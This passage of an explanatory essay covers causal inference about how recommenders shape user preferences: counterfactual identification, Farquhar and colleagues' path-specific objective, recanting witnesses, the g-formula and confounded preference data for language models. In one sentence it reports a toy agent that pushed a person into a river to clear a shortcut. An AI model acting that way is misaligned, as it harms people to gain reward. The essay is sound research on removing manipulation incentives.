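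They test the method on simulated ellipses, where a model sees one point and must infer the rest of the ellipse. An earlier method with one-to-one equations had an average error of 607% when nothing confounded the data. Theirs had an error below 1%, although a similar model without the least-movement rule also did well, at 2.3%. They could measure these errors because they had drawn the ellipses themselves. For chest X-rays, where nobody knows the true counterfactual images, they checked other properties, such as whether reversing a change restores the original image, and warned that passing these checks doesn't prove the answers are correct.

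In *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, Chen and Du (2025) aim to determine the answers to all counterfactual questions at once. They put the parts of an outcome in a fixed order and assume that each part depends only on its own noise and the noise of earlier parts, and that it either always rises or always falls as its own noise increases. They also assume that the noise terms behind different variables are independent and that we know which variables can cause which. All models that meet these conditions and fit the observed distribution agree on every counterfactual. Chen and Du also prove a more general theorem, but it requires knowing how outcomes in one world map to outcomes in the other, which they acknowledge is hard to verify in practice.

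Trajectories are ordered in time, so the method would start with January, matching our user's rank as before. For February, it would compare her only with people on the recommender who had the same January taste as her. If she is at the 30th percentile of February taste in that group, it would give her the 30th percentile among people on the baseline who had the January taste inferred for her. It would continue this way through December. Unlike matching each month separately, this always produces a path that is possible on the baseline.

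The method assumes that whatever made her February unusual for someone with her history would have made it equally unusual without the system. That is reasonable if she lost interest that month because of a family illness. But if she lost interest because the recommender happened to show her a run of dull political videos, she would not have seen them without the system, and the method would still estimate that her interest would have dropped.

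### Dawid's objection

So far we have assumed that our user has a definite taste on the baseline, even though we can't observe it. In 2000 the statistician Philip Dawid challenged this kind of assumption. He argued that nobody can ever check a claim about how one person's two outcomes are related, even though conclusions may depend on that claim. Wu and Wang cite him for the view that a person's outcome under a policy is random. If so, our user may have no fixed baseline taste to discover.

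Suppose instead that the outcome is random. Every user has a 60% chance of acquiring the taste on the recommender and a 40% chance on the baseline, and nothing about her or the world settles in advance whether she will. People then don't divide into four types. The full answer to what our user's taste would have been on the baseline is that she would have had a 40% chance of acquiring it.

But even if chance plays a part, her own chance may not be 40%. The trial's results would be the same if some people were certain to acquire the taste and others were certain not to. We would also need to know how far chance events would turn out the same in both worlds. In the coin example from the opening section, the flip was random, but the coin would have landed tails whatever you had called.

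One reply is that outcomes seem random only because our equations omit some of the causes. In Balke and Pearl's model, the unknown factors that might influence Bob fully determine how he responds to Ann. Wu and colleagues follow Pearl in treating each person's missing outcome as a constant. Wu and Wang defend this more cautiously, as a device for reasoning about individuals.

The reply works better for some baselines than for others. Our user's temperament and the election would presumably have been the same without the recommender. But if the baseline is a random recommender, her path depends on random draws that never happened, so there is no fact about which videos she would have seen. Her counterfactual trajectory can only be a probability distribution over paths.

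Another reply is that we can't simply give up questions about individuals, because courts often ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Balke and Pearl apply their method to lawsuits over unsafe products. Dawid accepted that counterfactuals matter when we ask what caused something that has already happened, but he held that the answers may remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

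His critics now largely agree with him on that point. Wu and Wang concede that the assumptions needed to pair outcomes cannot be tested with the observed data, and they recommend that researchers usually report a range as their main result. For the trial above, that range is one third to 1.

Another kind of range makes sense even if outcomes are random. A researcher can use the baseline group alone to calculate an interval that would contain the baseline taste of, say, 90% of people with the user's recorded traits. This requires no assumption about pairing. The interval is often wide, partly because it ignores everything her year on the recommender reveals about her.

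The objection does not apply to questions about averages. The average trajectory under the baseline involves only one policy, so a developer can find it by running the trial, without asking whether anyone's other history is a fact.

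## Effects that bypass the user's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues propose a training objective that averages over users. Each user's contribution combines what would happen to her under two different actions, so even a trial of unlimited size may not determine the average.

### The path-specific objective

A recommender can raise its reward along several causal paths. A notification may bring a user to the app, where she watches something. It may also change what she likes, so that she watches more. Farquhar and colleagues want training to count the first effect and ignore the second. Their *path-specific objective* scores an action by the return it would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would have under a default action:

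score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z(b))]

- a is the action we are judging, and b is the default action.
- Z(b) is the course the user's preferences would take from now on if the system chose b.
- π is the policy we assume the system will follow at later steps.
- U is the total reward from now on, when the system chooses a and then follows π while the user's preferences follow Z(b).
- E is the average over the noise terms. One user's noise values fix both Z(b) and everything else that happens to her.

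Ordinary training uses Z(a) where this formula has Z(b). The published definition also subtracts the return under b, but that amount is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

Suppose an app can notify our user about tonight's political debate (a) or stay silent (b). In this invented example, the notification raises the chance that she opens the app from 50% to 80%, and the chance that she prefers political video tonight from 30% to 60%. Once in the app, she watches something 90% of the time if she prefers political video and 50% of the time if she doesn't. The company earns one point if she watches.

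| | Opens the app | Prefers political video | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 50% | 30% | 0.31 |
| Notification, ordinary training | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Notification, path-specific objective | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |

The last score is 0.8 × (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5), which includes the notification's effect in bringing her to the app but excludes its effect on her taste.

Because Z(b) is the same whichever action we judge, no action can score higher by changing preferences. In a toy environment that Farquhar and colleagues built, an agent trained this way no longer pushes a person into a river to clear a shortcut. The objective removes the incentive to change preferences, but the system may still change them as a side effect. If the notification scores highest because it brings her to the app, the company will still send it, and her taste will shift.

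### Two worlds in one formula

The last row of the table describes a user who can't exist, because she opened the app in response to a notification but her preferences developed as if she had never received one. Her outcome is a *nested counterfactual*, which is an outcome under one action with some variable held at the value it would have had under another action.

These quantities also come up far from recommenders. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, ask how much exercise prevents heart disease other than by improving cholesterol. To answer, we have to imagine changing how much someone exercises while her cholesterol stays where it would have been without the change. They prove that we can always rewrite a nested counterfactual as a sum of events without nesting. For a reward R and preferences Z, the rewritten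 form is

P(R(a, Z(b)) = r) = Σ P(R(a, z) = r and Z(b) = z), summing over the values z of Z.

The rewritten expression depends on how often R(a, z) = r and Z(b) = z occur together in the same person. This is hard to determine because the first event requires a world in which the system chose a, and the second requires a world in which it chose b.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2021) describes how a researcher could observe this directly. The researcher would assign someone to b, record the variable of interest, and then assign the same person to a while holding the variable at the recorded value. This can work if the first treatment wears off completely before the second begins, so it is poorly suited to a recommender that may be permanently changing people's tastes.

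The calculation in the table avoided the problem by assuming *cross-world independence*. Multiplying 80% by 30% is only correct if whether a user would open the app after a notification is independent of what she would prefer without one. If everyone who would prefer political video without a notification would also open the app after one, the score is 0.52. If as many of those people as possible would leave the app closed, it is 0.44. Data on notified users and on users who received no notification could be identical in all three cases.

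Structural causal models usually assume cross-world independence implicitly. If each variable has its own noise term, independent of the others, then variables that share no causes are independent even across worlds. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) shows how this assumption can fail even when nothing seems wrong.

In their example, researchers want to know how much knee replacement surgery improves quality of life other than by making people walk faster. A hypothetical gene damages the knee joint, and in people who haven't had surgery it affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. Surgery replaces the joint, so the gene no longer affects walking speed, but it worsens the scars from surgery, which lowers quality of life. The gene therefore doesn't confound the relationship between walking speed and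 quality of life in either group. But the nested counterfactual pairs a person's walking speed without surgery with her quality of life after it, and the gene affects both.

No known gene has all these properties, although Andrews and Didelez cite evidence for each part of the scenario. They simulated many versions of it. In one of the worst for a yes-or-no measure of quality of life, the true direct effect of surgery was a fall of 5.5 percentage points, but the standard formula gave a fall of 1.7. Without assuming cross-world independence, the same data were consistent with anything from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 57. Robins and colleagues construct a similar case from trials of a drug for river blindness. They point out that even randomizing both the treatment and the variable in the middle would not reveal the problem.

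Even the score for a single notification depends on an assumption that no experiment on these variables can check, and over longer periods that assumption isn't enough.

### The recanting witness

Farquhar and colleagues divide the user's world at each step into the delicate state Z, which here is her preferences, and the *robust state* S, which is everything else. The robust state can influence later preferences. For example, a user's subscriptions this month, which are part of S, can affect what she likes next month.

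Suppose the app offers new users two channels, one about football and one about politics, and asks them to subscribe to one. The system's action is the order in which it lists them. The user's subscription is S₁, the robust state after one step. It fills her feed for the next month, and by the end of the month it has shaped her preferences, Z₂. The company earns a reward when the feed suits her preferences. The order of the channels can therefore affect the reward along two paths:

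- order → subscription → reward
- order → subscription → later preferences → reward

The path-specific objective counts the direct path from the subscription to the reward but leaves out the path through later preferences. The subscription must therefore take its value under a on the first path and its value under b on the second. A variable that must take two different values in this way is called a *recanting witness*, after a witness in court who makes a statement and then takes it back.

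A recanting witness is a variable that the action affects directly and that then affects the outcome both along a path we want to count and along a path we don't. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl showed in 2005 that, if the noise terms are independent and we have recorded every common cause, the data identify a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) set out this criterion in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*.

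Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reverse the condition when they restate this theorem, but they apply the theorem correctly. They name S₁ as the variable that causes the problem and conclude that experiments can identify only one-step effects. The notification example was a one-step effect. Opening the app didn't influence what the user preferred that evening, so no variable was on both paths.

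Recanting witnesses are common outside recommenders too. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The organizers expected the workshops to reduce depression, partly by helping people find work. But the workshops may also have made people more confident, which could both help them find work and lift their mood directly. To measure how much of the benefit came through finding work, we would have to set each person's confidence at its workshop level for one of these effects and at its booklet level for the other.

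Unrecorded causes make identification harder. Suppose a close election makes people more likely to open the app and to want political video, and the company doesn't record how closely each user follows the election. Opening the app and preferring politics then share a hidden cause. In 2013 Shpitser extended the criterion to such cases by treating variables linked by hidden causes as one group, so that the whole group can recant. Here app use and preferences would form a group that recants, and even the one-step score would no longer be identified. Randomizing the notifications wouldn't help, because the company still wouldn't control who opens the app.

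For the channels, we can write out what is missing:

score(a) = Σ r(s, s′) × P(S₁(a) = s and S₁(b) = s′), summing over the possible subscriptions s and s′.

Here r(s, s′) is the average reward from a user who has subscription s and the preferences that subscription s′ would have given her. Experiments could in principle determine r, because it depends only on how subscriptions shape preferences and how well each feed suits each set of preferences. The other factor is the share of users who would choose s under one order and s′ under the other. We can't observe this share, because no user makes her first choice under both orders.

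We don't need it if r is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on s and one that depends only on s′, because we can then average each part separately, using data from one order at a time. This would be true if the company earned a flat fee for each subscription and a separate amount for each taste. But most of a recommender's reward comes from matching content to taste. The user model of Carroll and colleagues multiplies the two, so it can't be split this way.

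### Two models that every experiment confuses

A small version of the channel example shows how far apart the answers can be. Let the action be 0 if football is on top and 1 if politics is. Let S₁ be 0 if the user subscribes to football and 1 if she subscribes to politics. Preferences copy the subscription, so Z₂ = S₁. The reward is 1 if S₁ equals Z₂ and 0 otherwise. A fair coin e stands for whatever it is about each user that settles her choice. Here are two models of how she chooses:

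- By subject: S₁ = e. Half of the users pick politics and half pick football, whatever the order.
- By position: S₁ = e XOR action, which means that S₁ equals the action if e is 0 and is the opposite if e is 1. Half of the users pick the top channel and half pick the bottom one.

Half of the users subscribe to each channel, whichever one the company puts on top. Their preferences follow their subscriptions, and every user brings a reward of 1. Both are still true if the company assigns the subscriptions itself. If it could set preferences directly and let users choose their subscriptions, half of the users would end up with a feed that suits them, whichever channel was on top. If it set both preferences and subscriptions, those would determine the reward. Both models give the same results in all these cases, so no experiment on these variables can distinguish the two models.

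If football on top is the default (b = 0), we can score the action of putting politics on top (a = 1). If users choose by subject, each user has the same subscription under either order, so her subscription under a suits the preferences she would have developed under b, and the score is 1. If users choose by position, someone who picks the top channel subscribes to politics under a but would have become a football fan under b, and someone who picks the bottom channel has the opposite mismatch. No user's subscription under a suits the preferences she would have developed under b, so the score is 0.

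These are the highest and lowest scores the reward allows. Even with unlimited data from every experiment, a developer couldn't tell which one is right.

### Would independence or a simulator settle it?

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify their objective. They add that further assumptions "like counterfactual independence" would identify it, and that a designer can make such assumptions in a simulated environment. We can test this with the channel example.

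"Counterfactual independence" might mean that the noise terms of different variables are independent. Both channel models already satisfy this condition, since the coin affects only the subscription and no other variable has any noise. Farquhar and colleagues also include it in their definition of a causal model, so it can't be the extra assumption their objective needs. Andrews and Didelez explain why it isn't enough. Each variable's noise term is the same in every world, so the user's subscriptions under the two orders both depend on her one coin. Independence between different variables' noise terms doesn't determine how those two outcomes are related.

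The phrase might instead mean that her subscriptions under the two orders are independent of each other. This gives a single answer, a score of 0.5, because the subscription under a would match the one under b half of the time. But that answer is wrong in both models. It would be right in a third model, where each user has a separate coin for each order, and the experiments would look the same there too. Independence is also hard to believe about people. It implies that knowing what a user picked from one list would not help us predict what she would have picked from the other, even if she picked politics and has followed it all her life. Independence is more plausible if we compare only users with the same recorded traits, but those traits would have to capture everything lasting about a person that affects her choice.

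In a simulator, the objective has a definite value because the designer knows the equations and can run the same simulated user twice with the same coin. But that value depends on what the designer assumed when writing the equations. One designer might write users who choose by subject and get 1, while another might write users who choose by position and get 0. Both simulators would match every experiment on real users, so calibrating them more carefully wouldn't help.

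A designer could also draw a fresh coin for each world, as Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline does if we follow it literally. The preferences drawn this way are independent of the coin in the run we are scoring, so we get 0.5 again. The fresh draw also gives the default action a score of 0.5, which is wrong because putting football on top brings a reward of 1 from every user.

These differences can change what the system does. Suppose a sponsor pays the company an extra 0.3 for each user who sees politics on top:

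| How the simulator treats the coin | Score with politics on top | Score with football on top | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin per user, choice by subject | 1.3 | 1 | Politics on top |
| One coin per user, choice by position | 0.3 | 1 | Football on top |
| A separate coin for each order | 0.8 | 1 | Football on top |
| A fresh coin for every run | 0.8 | 0.5 | Politics on top |

If real users choose by position, a company that flips new coins will put politics on top, and every user will end up with the opposite of the taste she would have had under the default. The company won't notice this in its totals, because half of the users will still like each subject.

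Farquhar and colleagues accept that their estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but argue that all of them remove the incentive to control preferences. This is true of all four simulators in the table. Even a poor estimate of Z(b) doesn't give the system a reason to manipulate anyone. But with a poor estimate, the score is no longer tied to the user's own counterfactual preferences, and that connection was supposed to make the default a fair standard for judging an action's other effects.

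### Questions that data can answer instead

Researchers who study causal paths have long known about these problems. Several have proposed effects that are easier to identify, though each changes the question somewhat.

*Interventional effects* replace a person's own value with a random draw. Here, they measure the return an action would bring if each user received preferences drawn at random from those that similar users have under the default. Fresh coins compute this quantity, so 0.5 is the correct answer in both channel models. It doesn't require any facts about the same person in two worlds. But it describes a population whose tastes have been shuffled, in which a lifelong football fan may receive someone else's love of politics. Andrews and Didelez warn that effects defined this way may not add up to the total effect of an action, particularly when there is a recanting witness. For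 example, the default scores 0.5 although its true return is 1.

In 2023 Díaz proposed using random draws more selectively. One path keeps the witness's own value, and the other uses a random draw from the witness's distribution, called its *recanting twin*. This gives each path its own effect, and a separate term accounts for the rest of the total effect. A path's effect is zero whenever the path affects no one, so a nonzero effect shows that the path matters for someone. If the effect along a path has the same direction for everyone, the effect defined with the twin has that direction too.

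Twin effects are less reliable when people respond in different directions. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared them with the original effects in simulations of 320 settings in four scenarios. Depending on the scenario and setting, the two had opposite signs in 5% to 43% of cases and differed on which path mattered more in 15% to 56%. How often they differed depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's values in the two worlds, which no data can reveal. A company could use twin effects to check whether its recommender gains anything by changing tastes, but shouldn't rely on them to rank that gain against others.

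Robins and colleagues instead split the action itself into parts. Their example is a trial that persuades some smokers to quit. We want to know how much smoking would raise the risk of a heart attack if it didn't raise blood pressure. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure, and that the other substances in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure at all. Then we are asking what would happen to people who smoked cigarettes without nicotine. This question involves only one world, and if a manufacturer starts to sell such cigarettes, researchers can test the prediction in an experiment.

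Existing data are sometimes enough to predict the result of that experiment, even if everyone so far has had either both components or neither. Robins and colleagues prove that, when the data include all the relevant variables, this works only if no variable responds directly to both components. This condition corresponds to having no recanting witness.

For a recommender, the components must be features the company can switch on separately. Suppose a redesign introduced autoplay and a new ranking rule together. Both affect how many hours people watch, so the company can't tell from the old logs what autoplay would do alone. But it can give a random group autoplay with the old ranking rule and measure how much they watch. This experiment shows the effect of a design choice, which may be more useful to an engineer than the effect along a path. The experiment doesn't show what the redesign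 would earn if it left preferences alone, unless one component changes preferences and the other doesn't. In the channel example, the order of the list has no obvious parts to separate.

A witness may also be something the company never records, such as how angry a video makes a user. Her anger may affect both whether she shares the video and whether she returns tomorrow. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how to use two imperfect stand-ins for such a variable, such as a one-question survey and the tone of her comments. Among equally angry users who saw the same thing, the tone must be unrelated to sharing and returning. Among all equally angry users, whatever they saw, the survey answer must be unrelated to the system's action, to sharing and to the tone. The stand-ins must also carry enough information. If there are five levels of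 anger, for example, each stand-in needs at least five possible values. Researchers then look for a function of the survey answer whose average at each level of anger equals the average outcome at that level, and use it in place of the missing measurement.

This method finds the effect along the path that avoids the witness. If the system also made the share button more prominent, the method could find how much that change alone brings people back through sharing, with everyone's anger held at its default level. The recanting-witness problem doesn't arise because the witness has the same value throughout. The method still assumes cross-world independence, and it doesn't recover any effect that runs through anger. It wouldn't help with the channels, because there the order affects the reward only through the subscription.

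The last option is to keep the original question and accept a range of answers. In the channel example, the score before any sponsorship is the share of users who would make the same choice under either order. If users split evenly between the channels under both orders, that share can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that 95% subscribe to politics when it is on top and 90% do so when football is on top. Then between 5% and 15% of users choose differently under the two orders, so the score is between 0.85 and 0.95. The range is wider when users are more evenly divided between the channels.

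Stronger assumptions about the witness narrow the range to a single number. Rank preservation is enough if the witness is a continuous quantity, such as hours watched. For the channels, the equivalent assumption is monotonicity, which here means that moving politics to the top never makes anyone less likely to choose it. Monotonicity gives a score of 1 in the evenly divided case and 0.95 in the other. Andrews and Didelez describe using rank preservation this way, but knew of no practical study that had tried it. They recommend reporting the range whenever possible, even if it is wide, because it shows how much of any more precise answer comes from the assumptions.

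## When the system reacts to the user it is changing

A trial can measure the average taste users would have under a baseline. But most of a company's data come from ordinary use, where the system chose what to show each person based on what she had already done.

Suppose our user clicks on a video about the election. The next day, the recommender shows her another one. She watches it, becomes a little more interested, and clicks again. Sharma and colleagues draw this loop as a causal graph. Each rating depends on the user's initial preferences, her own history with the system, and possibly other users' feedback. Each recommendation depends on the logged histories of all users.

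Her state on any day therefore affects both what the system shows her next and what she will like later, which makes it a confounder. It is also partly a result of what the system showed her earlier. In Pearl's example in the opening section, the confounder was whether a user followed political accounts before she joined. The recommender couldn't have changed that, so averaging over it gave the right answer. The same adjustment fails when the system changes the confounder, as it does here.

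Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. The 2025 tutorial *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, helps predict both whether she will get the drug and whether she will survive. Earlier doses of zidovudine also affect the count.

### Two videos and a click

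An invented example shows what goes wrong. On Monday, an app shows a political video to a random half of 2,000 new users and records whether each user clicks on anything political that day. Of those who saw the video, 80% click, compared with 20% of the others. On Tuesday, the app shows a second political video, which has no effect on anyone, to 90% of the users who clicked and 10% of those who didn't. A month later, 70% of the users who clicked have a taste for political video, compared with 20% of the rest.

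| First video | Clicked | Second video | Users | With the taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | Yes | Shown | 720 | 504 |
| Shown | Yes | Not shown | 80 | 56 |
| Shown | No | Shown | 20 | 4 |
| Shown | No | Not shown | 180 | 36 |
| Not shown | Yes | Shown | 180 | 126 |
| Not shown | Yes | Not shown | 20 | 14 |
| Not shown | No | Shown | 80 | 16 |
| Not shown | No | Not shown | 720 | 144 |

We want to know how much more common the taste would be if the app showed everyone both videos than if it showed everyone neither.

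The share of users with the taste is 0.47 higher among the 740 who saw both videos (508 users, or 69%) than among the 740 who saw neither (158 users, or 21%). This difference overstates the effect of the videos because the app mostly gave the second video to people who had clicked. As a result, 97% of the users who saw both had clicked, although only 80% would click if the app showed both videos to everyone.

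An analyst who notices this might compare only users who made the same choice about clicking, but the first video changes people's taste by getting them to click, and this comparison removes that effect. Among users who clicked, 70% have the taste whether they saw both videos or neither, and among those who didn't, 20% do either way, so the comparison gives an effect of 0.

The true effect is 0.30. If everyone sees both videos, 80% click, and 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% end up with the taste. If everyone sees neither, 20% click, and 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30% end up with it. Anyone who knew the second video had no effect could have found the true effect by comparing the two halves of Monday's draw. The analyst doesn't know that, and needs a method that would also work if the second video had an effect.

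### The g-formula

The epidemiologist James Robins developed such a method in the 1980s, called the *g-formula*. It goes through events in the order in which they happened. To find how common the taste would be if everyone saw both videos, we first take the users who saw the first video and note what share of them clicked. Then we look at the users who saw both videos, and find how common the taste is among those who clicked and among those who didn't. Finally, we average these two figures, using the shares from the first step as weights. In symbols, where a₁ and a₂ are the two actions and l is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise:

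P(Y(a₁, a₂) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | a₁, l, a₂) P(l | a₁), summing over the values l of the click.

For both videos this gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, and for neither it gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.30. This differs from the earlier adjustment formula only in weighting by P(l | a₁), the share who click after that first action, instead of P(l), the share who click overall. Half of all users clicked, so the earlier formula would give 0.45 under both policies and an effect of 0.

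For a longer record, we add a term for each new state. With three videos and two chances to click, the formula is:

P(Y(a₁, a₂, a₃) = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | a₁, l₁, a₂, l₂, a₃) P(l₂ | a₁, l₁, a₂) P(l₁ | a₁), summing over l₁ and l₂.

The baseline can be a fixed list of videos or an older recommender that also reacts to clicks. With an older recommender, the calculation uses whatever it would have shown after each click. *gfoRmula*, a software package for these calculations, can handle baselines that respond to the record so far or that choose at random.

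We can also get the answer by weighting people. A user who clicked had a 90% chance of seeing the second video, so the 720 who clicked and saw both videos stand for 720 / 0.9 = 800 people. A user who didn't click had only a 10% chance, so the 20 who saw both stand for 20 / 0.1 = 200. Of these 1,000 people, 560 + 40 = 600 have the taste, or 60% again. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. It doesn't require a model of how people respond, but we have to know the probabilities with which the app acted.

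The wrong methods can reverse the direction of an effect. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, invented a cohort of 15,000 patients with two visits and every potential outcome known. Treating everyone at both visits would lower the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. An unadjusted comparison shows the risk rising from 39% to 51%. Adjusting for the patients' health at the second visit as if the first treatment hadn't affected it gives a risk of about 59% with or without treatment. The g-formula gives the correct 66% and 48%.

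### What the analyst doesn't need to know

The g-formula requires the usual consistency condition, along with overlap and *sequential exchangeability*. Overlap means that every action being compared had some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. Sequential exchangeability means that, at each step, among users with the same record so far, the system's choice is unrelated to how their preferences would develop under any of those actions.

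This doesn't mean the company has to record everything that affects a user's taste. Let's change the example so that half of the users are already keen on politics and the company doesn't know which ones. Keen users always click if they see the first video, and 40% of them click if they don't. For the other users, the figures are 60% and 0%. A month later, 80% of the keen users and 20% of the others have the taste, whichever video they saw. The overall click rates are still 80% and 20%, but now neither video affects users' taste.

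If we hold the click fixed, the first video appears to put people off politics. Among users who clicked, 57.5% of those who saw the video have the taste, compared with 80% of those who didn't. This happens because only keen users click without the video, while many others click with it. Among users who didn't click, the figures are 20% and 42.5%. This is *collider bias*, a false association that appears when we compare people who are alike on something with two separate causes. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* lists it as the second reason not to hold such a variable fixed. The first is that doing so blocks part of the effect.

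The g-formula still gives the right answer. With both videos, the share of users with the taste is 0.8 × 57.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 50%. With neither, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 42.5% = 50%. The calculation works even though nobody recorded who was keen, because the app chose the second video based only on the click.

Sequential exchangeability is easier to ensure with a recommender than in medicine, where researchers have to guess why doctors treated some patients and not others. It holds by design if the recommender uses only inputs that the company records and chooses at random using probabilities that the company also records. The company's log is then in effect a long series of small experiments with unequal but known odds, so the company doesn't need a theory of what makes people like politics.

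### Adjusting for the system's own predictions

Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) build a method on this fact in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*. They worry that a recommender gets people's preferences wrong because it learns from data it has shaped. In their example, one user likes drama and horror films and another likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to show both of them a drama, both rate it highly, and the system keeps showing them dramas. Eventually it models them as having the same taste.

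In Krauth and colleagues' causal graph, the system reacts to a user only through its current predictions of her preferences, which the company has on file. If the system made the same predictions about two users but showed them different films, the difference was due to chance. They therefore weight each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system would have recommended that film, given its predictions at the time, so ratings of films it was unlikely to show count for more.

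The basic version requires that the system could have recommended any set of items to any set of users at every step. Real systems often break this rule, for example by never showing someone the same film twice. For such cases they have a second version, which needs three other assumptions:

- Recommending a film to one user doesn't affect how she rates other films, or how other people rate anything, at the same step.
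- The effect of recommending a film on its rating stays the same over time.
- The system had some chance of recommending each film to each user at some point.

They tested the method only on simulated users. In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the average squared error of the predicted ratings was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with the best earlier correction and 1.82 with theirs. The method also beat an uncorrected recommender in two other simulations, although a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did better still.

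The method doesn't measure how a recommender changes people. In the causal graph, a user's true preferences affect all her ratings, but nothing the system shows her affects those preferences. Krauth and colleagues describe an extension in which preferences vary over time, but they would change in the same way whatever she watched. The second version also substitutes a film's ratings from one period for its ratings in another, which is a mistake if the system has changed her taste in between.

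An analyst could still use the logged probabilities to find the effect of a year of recommendations. They would calculate weights for the whole sequence from these probabilities, as in the example with two videos, and measure taste at the end. This requires the probabilities to be right at every step.

### Where adjustment breaks down

**Unrecorded inputs.** In the example where some users were secretly keen on politics, suppose the app uses a signal that reveals who is keen, such as how long people linger over headlines, to decide who sees the second video. The company doesn't log this signal. The app shows the second video to 90% of keen users and 10% of the others. The g-formula now gives 65% with both videos and 35% with neither, so the estimated effect is 0.30, the same as in the first example, but the true effect is 0.

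A modern recommender may use hundreds of signals. The company might not keep all of them, or might keep only their latest values rather than the ones the system used at the time. Logging the final probability of each choice would solve much of this problem, but the company can't add these probabilities to old logs if the signals are gone.

Sharma and colleagues note that a recommender may draw at random from the items with the highest predicted scores, or may always show the top one. If it always shows the top one, all users with the same record see the same thing, so we can't compare them with similar users who saw something else. Suppose that everyone who clicked got the second video and nobody else did. To find how common the taste would be with neither video, the g-formula requires data on users who didn't see the first video, clicked anyway and didn't see the second, but there are no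 such users. An analyst could assume that the second video has the same effect on everyone, but the answer would then depend on that assumption.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Causal Collaborative Filtering* that even developers with full access to a platform usually can't run large randomized trials, because random recommendations would greatly harm users' experience. They also point out that many standard recommendation algorithms assume users and items in the logged data were paired independently, which may be unrealistic when an earlier version of the system matched them.

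Even when a system randomizes a fair amount, very few users see only what the baseline would have shown them over a long period. Suppose that each decision has a 90% chance of matching the baseline. After 100 decisions, about 27 users in a million have a history that matches it throughout. After 365, the share is about 2 in 100 quadrillion, so no company could have enough users. Researchers can get around this by assuming that only a user's recent history matters and pooling people who are similar today. But someone asking how a year of recommendations has changed a person can't safely assume that the distant past has no effect.

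The company chooses what to show when our user opens the app, but she chooses when to open it and how long to stay. If a conversation with a friend gets her interested in politics, she may spend more time on the app and so see more political videos. If we then compared heavy users with light users, we would mistake the friend's influence for the app's.

Clinical trials have the same problem when patients change treatments. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* estimates what would have happened if patients in the control group hadn't switched treatment. Standard regression usually fails because earlier treatment affects the factors that lead people to switch. The g-formula and related methods can help if researchers have recorded those factors. Hospital records may show that a patient's disease got worse before she switched, but video platforms rarely have data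 on why someone opened the app.

If we compare two recommenders and let people use each one as much as they like, the hours they spend are part of the result and need no adjustment. The problem arises when we estimate the effect of the hours themselves, or what would happen if people didn't use a recommender.

**Outside events.** An election makes our user more interested in politics. It also makes millions of other people click on political videos, and the recommender learns from their clicks to show her more of them. In the log, political recommendations rise and then her interest in politics rises. We would see the same pattern if the recommendations had no effect on her.

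If the system was choosing at random with known probabilities, the company can compare users within the same week, since the election affected all of them. It can't do this when it needs to compare different weeks. If it introduced a new recommender for everyone in the month before the election, for example, it has no users who lived through the campaign with the old one. The effects of smaller events can also be hard to separate from the system's. A friend's new interest may influence our user both through conversation, which the company has no record of, and through the system, which learns from the friend's clicks.

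**Everyone in the usage log was using the system.** The log may still let us estimate what would have happened with a random feed, as long as the recommender gave every video some chance of being shown. But if the baseline is no system, its probability is zero for every user at every step, so the log contains no examples that we could weight more heavily to estimate it. Days when people barely used the app are a poor substitute, since people keep the tastes the app gave them and may have skipped it because they were ill or on holiday.

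More data of the same kind won't fix these problems. When an input is missing, a larger log only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong number, and when the system never took the action in question, it still gives no estimate. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* proves a version of this for a simple class of models in which every variable is 0 or 1. If the data never include some combination of values, and the models that fit the data give different answers for that combination, any method that learns only from those data has a worst-case expected error above a fixed minimum, no matter how much data there is.

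For the paper, the researchers also trained neural networks to classify handwritten digits, using 60,000 pictures in which ink color was correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Another million pictures with the same correlation would not have revealed the problem.

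### Preference data for language models

Language models learn from people's preferences too. Developers typically show someone two responses to a prompt, record which one she prefers, and train a *reward model* to predict such choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

The person who chooses between responses often also wrote the prompt. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue that this creates confounding, because a person's goal affects both what she asks and which answer she prefers. They believe they are the first to address this problem explicitly in preference learning for language models.

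Their example is a population of medical experts and ordinary users. Experts ask more specialized questions, which lead to responses full of technical terms, and they tend to like such responses. A reward model trained on these data might learn that technical answers to medical questions are good. But the data on such answers come mainly from experts, and a worried patient who got the same answer might hate it.

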